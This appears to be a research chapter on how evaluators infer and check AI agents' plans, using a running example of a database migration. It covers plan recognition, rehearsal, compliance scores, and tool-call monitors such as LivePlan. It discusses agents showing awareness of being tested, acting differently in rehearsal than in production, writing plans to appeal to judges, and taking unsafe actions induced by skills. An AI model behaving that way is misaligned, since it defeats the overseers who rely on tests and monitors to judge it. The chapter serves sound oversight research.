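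Stated plans are at greater risk than reasoning of being shaped to please graders, because a plan is usually part of the output and graders are supposed to read it. Training an agent on a plan-quality judge's scores would reward plans that appeal to the judge, whatever the agent did afterwards. It would be safer to reward the agent only when its plan scores well and it either follows the plan or openly revises it, and to evaluate the result with a judge not used in training.

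### What outside evaluators can read

All of this assumes that the evaluator can read the reasoning. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the evaluator can record everything the model writes. The developer of a closed model decides how much of the reasoning others can see. OpenAI's monitoring system for Astra reads the full reasoning along with the actions. ChatGPT users see less, and for OpenAI's first reasoning models, ChatGPT showed them a summary of the reasoning, according to the company's *o1 system card*.

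Some outside organisations get more access than users do, at least for a while. UK AISI's findings on Astra refer to its raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. At the same reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo couldn't have seen this awareness in the models' actions. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been the natural comparison, but Apollo had no access to its reasoning.

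OpenAI has released data and code from its monitorability evaluations so that other developers can report comparable results, although some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. Outside researchers who can't read a model's reasoning still can't use the tests to measure how informative that reasoning is.

A summary is a poor substitute for the agent's full reasoning because the evaluator can't tell what it leaves out. Suppose the database agent's reasoning includes "There isn't room for two copies, so the old table may have to go first." A summary might reduce this to "Considered storage and decided on the order of the steps." That would be accurate, but it would leave out the assumption the evaluator most needs to check. If a summary doesn't mention a risk, the evaluator can't know whether the agent dismissed the risk or never considered it.

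An evaluator who can't get the agent's full reasoning can require the plan to include a reason and the main assumption for each step. The agent may still leave out what really influenced it, but the evaluator can check a claim such as "the server has room for only one copy" against the server before anything runs.

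## Inferring a plan from actions

An evaluator who can read neither a plan nor the agent's reasoning can still examine the agent's actions. Some harnesses show each tool call before it runs. The agent may also be able to rehearse the job on a copy of the system, and earlier jobs usually leave trajectories. Records without plans can still support some conclusions about what an agent was going to do, although Jia and colleagues did not use their plan judge on agents with such records.

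### Working back from actions to goals

Plan recognition means inferring an agent's goal and plan from the actions it has taken so far. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, start with a list of possible goals and a prior probability P(G) for each one, which is how likely the goal is before anyone has seen the agent act. Once an observer has seen the actions O, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

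P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

The likelihood P(O | G) is how probable the observed actions O would be if the agent were pursuing goal G. P(O) is the same for every goal, so dividing by it only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Nobody can usually look up the likelihood, so Ramírez and Geffner estimate it from costs, on the assumption that agents tend to choose cheaper plans. For each goal, an ordinary planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the extra cost of including them, then

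P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

A high β means the agent rarely strays from the lowest-cost plan. If the cost is the same with or without the actions, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 1/2. If the actions are a detour, Δ is positive and the likelihood is below 1/2. If every plan for G must include the actions, the likelihood is 1, and Ramírez and Geffner call G a perfect predictor of them.

### Two plans that begin the same way

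Suppose the database agent has either a careful plan, in which it verifies the copy before it deletes the old table, or a careless plan, in which it never verifies anything. Both plans move the database, so the observer has to treat the verified copy as part of the goal only in the careful plan. The observer also has to use the looser model of the actions, which lets the agent delete the table at any time. Suppose the observer, from experience, assigns the careless plan a prior probability of 20%.

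The agent begins by exporting the records. Both plans need the export, so its likelihood is 1 under each, and the probability of the careless plan stays at 20%. Cleaning the addresses doesn't change that probability either.

An observer with a complete log can estimate how likely each next action is under each plan. In this invented example, a careful agent almost always imports the records next, while a careless one is equally likely to import them or delete the old table.

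| Next action | Likelihood if careful | Likelihood if careless | Probability of the careless plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import the records | 99% | 50% | 11% |
| Delete the old table | 1% | 50% | 93% |

The import is only mildly reassuring. If the agent then switches the application over, the observer learns little more, because a careful agent may also switch before it verifies. The observer may therefore see no strong evidence of the careless plan until the deletion, which is what the observer wanted to prevent.

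Costs matter when the agent does something it didn't need to do. The careful plan requires the verification, so its likelihood there is 1. For a careless agent it would be a detour, and the more it costs, the less likely such an agent is to take it. With β = 1 and the prior of 20%, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives:

| Extra cost of verifying | Likelihood if careless | Probability of the careless plan afterwards |
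|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 11% |
| 1 | 27% | 6% |
| 3 | 5% | 1% |

The formula also allows for actions that the observer missed. This is useful when the log is incomplete, but it can be too generous, because an unrecorded verification could have come before an observed deletion. With a complete log, the observer can rule out an unrecorded verification.

### How well plan recognition works

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem, with 15 problems for each setting. In one domain, a hacker's goal was one of 15 possible combinations of attacks on a set of servers. Given 10% of the hacker's actions, the method always ranked the true goal first, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first place. Given half the actions, it ranked only the true goal first. Early actions were less revealing when the method had to guess which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks,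 where 10% of the actions left an average of six words tied.

Each word problem took 20 to 35 minutes with a planner that guarantees optimal plans. A faster planner took less than a minute, but when only 10% of the actions were observed, it never ranked the true word among the most likely.

These tests favoured the method because the hidden plans came from the same domain models that the observer used and, in the hacker and blocks tests, were optimal. The method also assumes that every action has a predictable effect, that the observer knows the initial state and that the true goal is on the list of possible goals. If "free up disk space" is not on the list, the method cannot infer it from any amount of evidence.

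The formula is also an approximation, because it compares only the most efficient plan that fits the observations with the most efficient plan that doesn't, without counting how many there are of each. If a goal has four equally efficient plans and only one fits the observations, the likelihood should be about a quarter, but the formula gives a half.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used similar reasoning to model how people guess what others are trying to do. They write Bayes' rule as

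P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The environment appears because an action that is efficient in one place can be wasteful in another. Each movement has a cost, and the model assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. While the dot's path was about the shortest route to two of the goals, A and B, people rated those two about equally likely. They became confident only after the dot had passed an obstacle and turned towards one of the two goals.

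People also drew conclusions from what the dot didn't do. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. If the dot went around the wall instead, people considered B less likely well before the dot turned towards another goal. Someone observing the database move could similarly infer the agent's intention before it deletes anything. If the agent pays for extra storage to keep both tables, although deleting the old one first would have been cheaper, it probably intends to use the old table again, perhaps to check the copy.

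Baker and colleagues compared several models of these judgements. The most accurate model assumed that goals usually stay the same but occasionally change. This assumption also suits an agent that revises its plan after an error. An observer who assumed a fixed plan would give too much weight to careful behaviour from before the revision, while one who looked only at the latest action would ignore most of the evidence.

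Inverse planning can handle actions with uncertain results. But Ramírez and Geffner point out that Baker and colleagues' approach requires the observer to compute, for every goal, the best achievable value of every action in every state. That is feasible in a small maze but not on a company's servers.

Both methods are also less reliable if the agent is bad at planning. A database agent that skips the verification may have done so deliberately or by mistake. A developer trying to fix the agent needs to know which, but an evaluator who only wants to protect the records doesn't.

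### Letting the agent show its plan on a copy

The action that reveals an agent's plan may also be the one that causes harm. Rehearsal avoids this problem. If the agent does the whole job on a test server, it can delete the old table there without hurting anyone, and the evaluator can judge the complete sequence of actions as if it were a stated plan.

After rehearsing on a test server, the agent may act differently on the real system, because a language model's choices vary between runs. The harness could replay the rehearsed calls instead of letting the agent start again. That keeps the sequence the same, but some calls may contain file names or record counts from the test server, and the real system may return different results. The harness should therefore stop if a result doesn't support the remaining steps, for example if verification on the real system finds 39,990 records instead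 of 40,000.

An agent can also rehearse an action using a language model as the simulator. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". The simulator predicts the next page, and the agent can change its plan if the predicted page shows an error or an unexpected charge.

A simulator must track what has changed, or its later results may contradict earlier ones. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the simulating model proposes the effects of an action and the result the agent will see. The harness first applies the effects to a copy of the simulated state. If they are invalid, the default policy discards them but still returns a result to the agent, while a stricter policy records a failure. The stricter policy is better for judging a plan. Under the default policy, the agent might read that an import had succeeded while the simulated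 table was still empty, and the evaluator would blame the wrong step.

Simulating as little as possible also helps. *SWE-World* (2026), a training system for programming agents, lets the agent read and edit files in a real file system and uses a language model only to predict what happens when code runs. Its designers worried that a simulated file system could invent files or their contents and badly mislead the agent.

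Rehearsal results are least likely to hold in the real system when it has undocumented rules, such as a nightly job that locks the customer table. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how accurately language models simulate a tool when given its code and the starting state, and cautions that environments with implicit rules need separate validation.

The agent may also behave differently if it realises it is in a rehearsal. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and a server named "staging" would be an obvious clue. An agent might verify the copy there and skip the check on the real server, or take risks in the rehearsal that it would not take with real customers.

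### What programming agents do with and without a plan

A model's tendencies in past trajectories may be a better guide to its next action than the assumption that it prefers efficient plans. Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, running on four models: GPT-5 mini, Devstral-small, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

Rules assigned each action to a phase:

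- Navigation: the agent looks through files and directories.
- Reproduction: it writes or runs a new test before it has edited the application's code.
- Patch: it edits the application's code.
- Validation: it writes or runs a new test after an edit.

The same command can belong to different phases depending on when it runs. Running tests that were already in the project counts as regression testing, which isn't part of the standard plan. Remaining actions, such as checking which packages are installed, go into a general category. These labels describe what the agent attempted, not how well it did it, so a worthless test after an edit still counts as validation.

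The agents worked under eight settings. One gave them the standard plan, with the four phases in the order above, and another gave them no plan. Each of the other six varied the first by removing reproduction, removing validation, adding regression tests, adding a summary of changes, moving the patch before reproduction, or repeating the standard plan every five steps.

Without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through all four phases in order. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models tended to read some files, edit the code and stop. Even before DeepSeek-V3 had edited anything, an evaluator who knew this would have good reason to expect it to submit an untested patch.

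Every model fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The loss was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose usual behavior already resembled the plan, and large for DeepSeek-R1. But each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. After Liu and colleagues set aside bugs with inconsistent results, between 4 and 16 per model remained. In these cases, the agent had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have seen the solution in its training data.

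### Why a poor plan can be worse than none

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan, meaning the standard plan with reproduction or validation removed, hurts more than no plan. They did not test plans with wrong or dangerous steps.

One reason seems to be that agents treat a phase missing from the plan as an instruction to skip it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it relied on that phase to find and correct bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse.

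DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence. With reproduction removed, it wrote malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 bugs in the main benchmark. But it did so on 413 when the only change was a request for a summary at the end, so its failures may have come more from its sensitivity to the prompt than from the quality of the plan.

If a database agent behaves like GPT-5 mini, a plan without a verification step could make it skip a check it would otherwise have done. Repeating a good plan may help, since the reminders every five steps raised every model's success rate. The reminders raised plan compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so they may have helped the other models in another way, perhaps by bringing the agent back from irrelevant parts of the code.

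### A score for how closely actions match a plan

Liu and colleagues measure plan compliance with three ratios:

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the trajectory.
- Order is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of kinds of unplanned phase that appear.

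The compliance score is their geometric mean:

Compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Suppose the plan for the database move is to export, clean, import, verify, switch and delete. One agent exports, cleans, deletes, imports and switches. It covers five of the six phases, four of them (export, clean, import and switch) in the planned order. A second agent completes all six phases in order but also checks the disk space, makes a backup, tests the import on a sample, reads the logs and copies late changes.

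| Agent | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes early and never verifies | 5/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 | 0.82 |
| Follows the plan and takes five extra precautions | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/11 | 0.82 |

The two agents get the same score, although one risked losing every record and the other did more than the plan required.

Skipping a phase lowers the compliance score twice, because it reduces both the coverage and order scores. A programming agent that only navigates and patches gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 0.63 for compliance, even though it did those two phases in the right order. The order score depends only on when each phase first appears. If the database agent verifies the copy, imports a second batch of records and then deletes the old table without verifying again, it still gets full marks for order.

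A low score can also reflect good judgement. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the report already showed where it was, and followed the plan more closely on harder bugs. As a result, its failed attempts were slightly more compliant than its successful ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also scored lower for running the project's existing tests, which is usually a good idea. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against training agents to maximise compliance.

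Comparing a trajectory with a reference trajectory is usually even stricter, because it can require particular actions and not just phases. As with reference plans, a direct copy between the databases would score lower. An evaluator can avoid this by checking only what every acceptable trajectory has in common. For the deletion, it could require the agent to verify the copy after its last change to the new table and before it deletes the old one. Any trajectory that meets this requirement passes, and both the early deletion and the unverified second batch fail.

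### When the outcome is misleading

An agent's success rate is even weaker evidence of its plan than a compliance score. If 2% of imports lose records, a careless agent that never checks will still succeed 98% of the time, almost as often as a careful agent.

A programming agent can also succeed because the model remembers the answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that Devstral-small did this, since it sometimes wrote correct patches without any validation. To reduce the problem, they repeated their experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark designed to overlap less with training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average, but they could compare the models on only 31 bugs because no model had fixed any of the other bugs under the standard plan.

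An agent's failure to achieve a harmful goal can also mislead an evaluator. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests with and without "skills", which are reusable instructions for ordinary tasks such as uploading a file. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 included an unsafe action when the agent had them. In 24 of those 50, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so an evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have missed the unsafe action.

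### Checking an action without knowing the plan

An evaluator can sometimes stop a bad action without working out the agent's plan. Zhang and colleagues tested a check in which a language model reviews every tool call before it runs. The checker receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete proposed call and a description of the tool, but not the agent's reasoning or skills. It returns "allow" or "block", and a blocked call ends the run. If the checker crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid answer, the harness blocks the call.

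The table shows results for agents with skills. A run counts as unsafe if the agent carries out at least one unsafe action in response to a harmful request.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs, unchecked | Unsafe runs, checked | Harmless tasks completed, unchecked | Harmless tasks completed, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (online services and other tools) | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
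| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The check prevented many unsafe actions without access to any reasoning, but 44% of the household runs were still unsafe. Some of the lost harmless tasks may have failed because a blocked call ends the run, whereas TRIAD lets the agent revise a rejected step.

A check like this works best when the danger is visible in what has already happened. If the database agent proposes to delete the old table and the log contains no verification, the checker can block the call, whatever the agent was planning to do next. It doesn't need 93% confidence that the plan is careless, because waiting for a verification does far less harm than losing the records.

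Other actions are dangerous only because of what follows. Blocking customers' changes for a few minutes is fine if the agent soon copies the late changes and switches the application over, but the log can't show whether it will. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies the general problem that blocking unsafe actions one at a time may not make the whole task safe. In this case, the harness could limit how long customers' changes stay blocked.

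Fixed rules can replace the language model when the required order of steps is known. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which labels each proposed step and can stop an agent from submitting a patch it hasn't validated. LivePlan also uses the agent's reasoning to detect when the agent is repeating itself without making progress. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, it raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 21.8% to 34.1%. Prewritten advice alone raised the rate to only 25.0%, so most of the gain depended on advice from a stronger model.

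LivePlan lets the agent go ahead after a set number of consecutive blocks. This keeps a programming agent from getting stuck, and a bad patch can usually be undone. If the blocked action would delete a customer table, the harness should stop and ask a person instead.

### Looking for plans inside the model

Researchers have also looked for plans in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. Much of this work uses rhyming couplets, because a model that chooses the rhyming word in advance has to write a line that leads to it.

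*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between finding information about a future word in a model's activations and showing that the model uses it. A probe, a simple program trained to read information from activations, can find the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the text changes. In three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters, probes reading activations at the end of a poem's first line found more information about the coming rhyme in larger models.

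*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that, to show planning, a model's internal representation of a future word must affect not only that word but also the words leading up to it. It cites an earlier experiment on rhymes that found this effect on the earlier words. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly alters a model's internal representation of a future word and checks whether the words before it change as well.

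These studies concern words in a text, not tool calls, and the signal may not extend many steps ahead. In an experiment where models generated random samples, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that the signal weakened drastically with each step further ahead. The database agent's deletion might come dozens of calls after the export, and much of what the agent does in between depends on results it hasn't seen yet. Even if a probe detected during the export that the model was already representing the deletion, the evaluator would still need to know whether the agent would verify the copy first.
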